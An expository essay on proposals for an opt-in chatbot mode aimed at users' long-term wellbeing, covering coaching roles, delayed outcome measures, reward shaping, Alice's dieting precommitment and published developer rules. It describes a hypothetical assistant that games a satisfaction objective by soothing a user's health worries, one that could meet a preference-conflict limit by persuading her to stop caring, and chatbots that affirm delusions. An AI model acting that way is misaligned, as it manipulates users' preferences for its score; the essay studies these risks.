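A detailed history of how someone has changed is also sensitive. *STALE* warns that better memory could help companies build lasting profiles, infer private facts and make people more dependent on their assistants. Users should therefore be able to delete old notes, even though they would lose some evidence of how the assistant had affected them.

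## An assistant mode aimed at long-term wellbeing

An assistant can't tell from a record of how a user has changed which changes to go along with. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users decide part of this in advance. They want chatbot providers to offer at least one widely available mode that developers train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing and that users can switch on. The ordinary assistant would remain the default.

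In their view, every chatbot's objective already determines when to measure wellbeing, whose wellbeing counts and what role the assistant plays, even if nobody made these choices deliberately.

| Question | Ordinary chatbot | Wellbeing mode |
|---|---|---|
| When? | Success is whatever the user approves at the end of a reply | Success depends on later results, such as clarity, regret and progress towards goals |
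| Whose? | The current user's satisfaction | The user's wellbeing, with limits on harm to others and to shared facts, and checks on who gets agreement and who gets challenged |
| What role? | Does what the user asks unless a safety rule intervenes | The user picks a role; the assistant may disagree but must give a reason, and the user can overrule it |

Training a chatbot on the satisfaction of the man who shouted at his sister doesn't teach it to consider her, because she isn't in the conversation. Training it on his long-term satisfaction wouldn't necessarily help, since he might be happy a year later without her. The mode would therefore limit the harm the chatbot may do to other people for its user's benefit, though the proposal leaves open how strict that limit should be.

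### Concierge, collaborator and coach

Suppose a man asks for help with a resignation letter. A *concierge* writes it. A *collaborator* thinks the decision through with him, perhaps by asking what he would do next. A *coach* challenges him when it matters, for example by reminding him that he planned to save six months' rent before leaving. The coach must briefly explain its objection, citing evidence or goals he has stated, and he can still tell it to write the letter.

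Anderson and colleagues think current chatbots act as a compliant concierge almost everywhere, so people who want a different kind of help get either agreement or a refusal. But choosing a role at the start may not be enough. They cite news reports of users who mentioned lost sleep and growing distress while the chatbot stayed just as enthusiastic.

The proposed mode would detect patterns within or across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, describe the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. If that didn't help, it could make firmer suggestions or recommend outside support. This would require a good deal of monitoring, and someone who switched on the mode for career advice might not expect it to track their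 sleep.

### Follow-ups and training signals

To find out whether the mode works, developers would follow up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the particular decision. Developers would use the answers only for evaluation at first, and for training once researchers had validated them.

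Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and bad for privacy. Missing answers could distort the results badly. Suppose 40 of 100 users regret the advice they received, but only a tenth of them reply, while half of the satisfied users do. The developer gets 4 regretful replies and 30 satisfied ones, and concludes that 12 per cent of users have regrets.

Training on results that appear late is harder than measuring them. In one of the paper's examples, a user keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous behaviour shows romantic interest, and the chatbot keeps replying that the other person is probably busy. Each reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest assessment of the situation. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that might help, which differ greatly in cost.

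The cheapest method is to score single replies on features that psychologists link to wellbeing. A reply might score well if it helped the user live with uncertainty, consider the other person's point of view, or feel supported without being told they were right. Until researchers check these features against later outcomes, they are only another proxy for long-term wellbeing.

A more expensive method trains a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Developers can use its predictions to give the chatbot a score after every reply, through a technique called *potential-based shaping*. If Φ is the predicted outcome, each step earns a bonus of

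γΦ(after) − Φ(before),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1, and the prediction is 4 at the start, 6 after the first reply and 5 after the second. Developers set Φ to 0 once the conversation is over. The bonuses are then +2, −1 and −5, which add up to −4. Any other conversation that started with a prediction of 4 would have the same total. The bonuses therefore indicate which replies seemed to help, but the real outcome still determines which policy is best. The method doesn't settle what counts as a good outcome, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

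The most expensive option is to compare whole series of conversations and prefer those that left users with less regret or greater clarity. This resembles training on hindsight feedback, except that developers would wait for real outcomes. They would combine these signals with separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's agency, and set limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. The weight given to each signal and target would depend on the role the user chose for the assistant, so a coach could sacrifice more of the user's immediate comfort than a concierge could.

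### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with an example of someone who might well switch on such a mode. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

The assistant could obey her first request. This gives priority to what Alice wanted when she was thinking about her health and expected to be tempted. Her request is a *precommitment*, a choice that restricts one's own later choices, like Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Ulysses knew roughly when the danger would be over, but Alice's rule has no end date, so the assistant would go on refusing even if she recovered or found that the diet made her miserable. It could have avoided some of this problem by asking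 her at the start how long the rule should last and what would release her from it.

Obeying the second request respects her present choice over her earlier one, but it makes the first request useless. The rule applies only when she asks for unhealthy food, and every such request would cancel it. An assistant that will do this should tell her at the start, because she may want another way to keep to her diet.

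A cooling-off delay gives authority to whichever wish lasts. With some invented numbers, suppose 70 per cent of such requests come from cravings that Alice will disown by the morning, and the rest from a considered change of mind. Giving in to a craving costs her 4 points, and refusing a considered request costs 10. A half-hour wait costs 1 point if her request is considered and nothing if it is a craving, and a quarter of cravings outlast it. The average costs are:

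- obeying the first request: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- obeying the second: 0.7 × 4 = 2.8
- waiting half an hour: 0.7 × 0.25 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.

If nine-tenths of cravings outlasted the wait, the penalty for waiting would rise to 2.82 points, and the assistant might as well order the food at once. Developers could measure how long cravings last, but the points are harder to justify. The 4 is how bad a burger is to the Alice who made the rule, and the 10 is how bad a refusal is to the Alice who wants to drop it. Putting both on one scale requires a prior decision about how much each Alice's view counts. Persistence is also an imperfect test, because an addiction can last for years without the person endorsing it.

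The length of the delay should depend on what she is asking for. Delaying dinner by a day amounts to refusing it, but she loses very little if she has to wait a day to drop the rule. Her message asks for both, so the assistant could order tonight's meal and ask her tomorrow whether she still wants to give up the diet. It would have to limit how often it did this, because enough exceptions could amount to dropping the rule.

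The assistant could also ask what has changed, so that its choice between the two requests depends on her reasons rather than on which came first. Her doctor may have told her that the diet is no longer necessary, so the rule has served its purpose. She may have decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live a little longer, which is a real change in preference. Or she may be tired and hungry, which is the situation she made the rule for. The assistant could show her the original request in her own words and let her respond to it.

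However, a hungry person can easily think of a reason, and the assistant has to decide which reasons count. Asking every time would also be tiresome. On the evidence of the example alone, a sensible combination would be to ask once, delay any permanent change to the rule, and let her decide about a single meal. That gives her present self more authority than she originally wanted, but a strict refusal would mostly send her to another app. If the assistant controlled her shopping and payments, both its refusals and its mistakes would have a much greater effect.

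### An assistant that removes the regret

Carroll and colleagues continue the story with an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health raised satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating unhealthily without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

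This case is difficult for the wellbeing mode because two of its suggested measures, regret and progress towards the user's goals, can give opposite results. Alice has no regrets, so the assistant scores well on regret. It scores badly on progress if the developer uses the goals she began with, but not if the developer uses her current ones.

Developers could compare the two measures and investigate cases where they differ. They could also use facts that don't depend on the opinion of either Alice, such as a blood test result or whether she understands the risks. If she had stopped worrying because the assistant had misled her about those risks, her satisfaction would do little to justify the assistant's behaviour. But if she understood them and no longer minded, a bad blood test result wouldn't prove that her new priorities were wrong.

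### Paternalism and the override

Coaching can become coercive, and people disagree about what wellbeing is, so a developer may define it in its own way. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by making the mode voluntary, requiring the assistant to give reasons whenever it pushes back, and letting the user override it or leave the mode. They concede that some paternalism remains, since defaults, labels and menu wording can steer people, and they want these choices audited too.

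The override also lets Alice give in to the impulse that the mode was supposed to help with. If she can dismiss the coach with one tap, it protects her only when a reminder is enough. A delay before the override takes effect would protect her better, but it would also make the charge of paternalism harder to answer, because the assistant would be acting against her current wishes during the delay. Letting her choose the delay when she switches on the mode is better than having the developer choose it, but it still assumes that her earlier preference should count for more than her current one.

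Voluntary limits can help, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found with screen time, but someone who doesn't see a problem has little reason to switch on a mode that addresses it. For example, a user whose chatbot has agreed that his relatives are plotting against him is unlikely to choose a coaching mode. Others may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, as just over half did when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three kinds of chatbot.

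Turning the mode on for everybody would reach these people, but it would remove the consent that made the mode acceptable. Less drastically, the ordinary assistant could suggest the mode when it detects signs of trouble. It would sometimes be wrong about who was in trouble, but people can ignore a suggestion. The ordinary assistant also needs a minimum standard, such as not endorsing delusions, because an optional mode can't protect people who never choose it.

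### Different ideas of a good life

A coach has to decide what to challenge. If a woman turns down a job abroad to look after her parents, one coach might see fear of independence, while another might see a daughter doing what she values. Anderson and colleagues would have the coach base its objections on her stated goals. This helps if she has said that family comes first, but less if she has mentioned both her career and her parents, because the coach must then choose which goal to remind her of.

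*Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that the ingredients of a good life vary between cultures and stages of life, though some, such as social connection, are widely important. It compares current work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on treating illness and offered less insight into what makes a life go well. A chatbot that avoids every prohibited behaviour can still be mediocre, and may do subtle harm over long use.

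The paper proposes that users choose what their system aims at, with strict obedience as one option, instead of developers filling this gap with one account of flourishing. It distinguishes *consented guidance*, where a user authorises a system to help them act in line with their higher-order goals, from *technocratic imposition*. Communities could also adapt a general model to their own values. In the woman's case, a community's adaptation might only change who makes the decision for her, since she and her community may disagree about what she owes her parents.

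Alice's first request is a clear case of consented guidance. The distinction is less useful for her second request, because she has now withdrawn her consent, and she made the first request to stop herself from doing that on impulse. *Positive Alignment* lists how users can meaningfully opt in as one of the questions that need more research.

### Beyond a single mode

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, call the narrow focus on immediate preferences *alignment myopia*, and want to change how developers align generative AI in general. They sort its possible long-term effects into four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and agency. The plan for a separate mode has a gap when it comes to thinking skills. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made work more productive at first, but the specialists' expertise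 gradually eroded.

A doctor reading scans would presumably leave the wellbeing mode off, because she is working and can judge the AI's help straight away. She could be right to be satisfied each time and still lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. A mode for life advice would therefore miss some long-term harm. Denton and colleagues, however, offer less for a developer to build. They call for measures that follow people over months or years and ways to turn the results into training objectives, and they acknowledge that diary studies and panels are hard to scale up.

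They also don't want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. They ask developers to find out when the two conflict, and to state whose welfare a system serves, over what period and according to which values. Anderson and colleagues ask for similar openness about each mode, so the papers agree on much of what companies should disclose.

Kanwal and Tran take a different approach by making rules for how an assistant may shape preferences. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. Alice wants a burger, has a goal of eating well and perhaps thinks of herself as someone who keeps her promises. If Dₜ measures how strongly the layers conflict at step t, one of their rules requires

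D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε,

where ε is the most conflict the designer will allow. An assistant could meet this limit by helping Alice enjoy healthier food. It could also meet it by persuading her to stop caring about her health, which would remove the conflict just as well. The rule needs their other limits, on the amount of influence and on false beliefs, to exclude the second method.

Kanwal and Tran would have an assistant keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. In Alice's case, this supports being more lenient about one meal than about giving up her diet, because a single burger is easy to make up for. They also think the requirements should be stricter for systems that persist, personalise or have a large influence. These criteria seem a better guide than whether the user has switched on a particular mode, since an ordinary assistant that someone consults every day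 may influence them more than a coach they try twice.

### What developers' rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on this subject for their models in general. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

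The constitution also tells Claude to avoid paternalism and respect people's decisions about their own lives. In one example, Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants to fix a bug but should then do it the user's way. This suggests that Claude should remind Alice of her earlier request and then help with the order. But the test of what she would endorse on reflection might favour the earlier request. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, so it leaves conflicts like this to Claude.

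An article in Lawfare criticises the constitution for building on the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, with the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. Another difficulty is that Anthropic wants people to leave conversations feeling better off, and the trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that a useful talk about a personal problem could fail to have that effect.

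OpenAI relies more on instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording allows OpenAI to increase time on the site that it considers beneficial, so the commitment depends on how OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, says that models should help people make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and give critical feedback when appropriate.

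OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command to reconcile conflicting instructions. OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because that would make the company an arbiter of morality on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. An earlier version of the spec gave priority to the later of two instructions with equal authority, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, so Alice would get her burger under that rule.

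These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models sometimes don't follow them. OpenAI has published test scenarios to measure how well its models comply. These tests can show whether a reply follows the rules, but not whether the user was better off months later.

### Testing the mode

Many chatbot users can already get something like a coach by asking for one. Anderson and colleagues doubt that instructions and menus are enough while training still rewards approval, because the two will keep conflicting. They argue for the mode but don't report a trial of it.

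Companies have mixed incentives to offer a wellbeing mode. A company that earns more from heavier use loses money when its assistant sends people back to their friends. A flat monthly subscription weakens the incentive to encourage heavy use, since extra messages add to the company's costs, but the company still wants subscribers to renew. Some people might pay more for an assistant they trusted to tell them when to stop. They would need evidence that it served their long-term wellbeing, so Anderson and colleagues want any company that markets a wellbeing mode to disclose what it optimises for and publish the results.

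A trial could randomly assign volunteers to either the mode or the ordinary assistant. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group, but the result would apply only to people who volunteer. A company could instead randomise who is offered the mode, which would measure the effect of offering it to everybody, including people who refuse it. If one person in five accepted, and the mode helped only them, the average effect would fall to 0.02 standard deviations and the trial would need about 40,000 people per group.

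The largest chatbot companies have enough users for either design, but waiting for the results is harder. A change in Alice's diet might take months to affect her health, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to repeat the evaluations after every major update, to check whether the new version is more affirming or more withholding.
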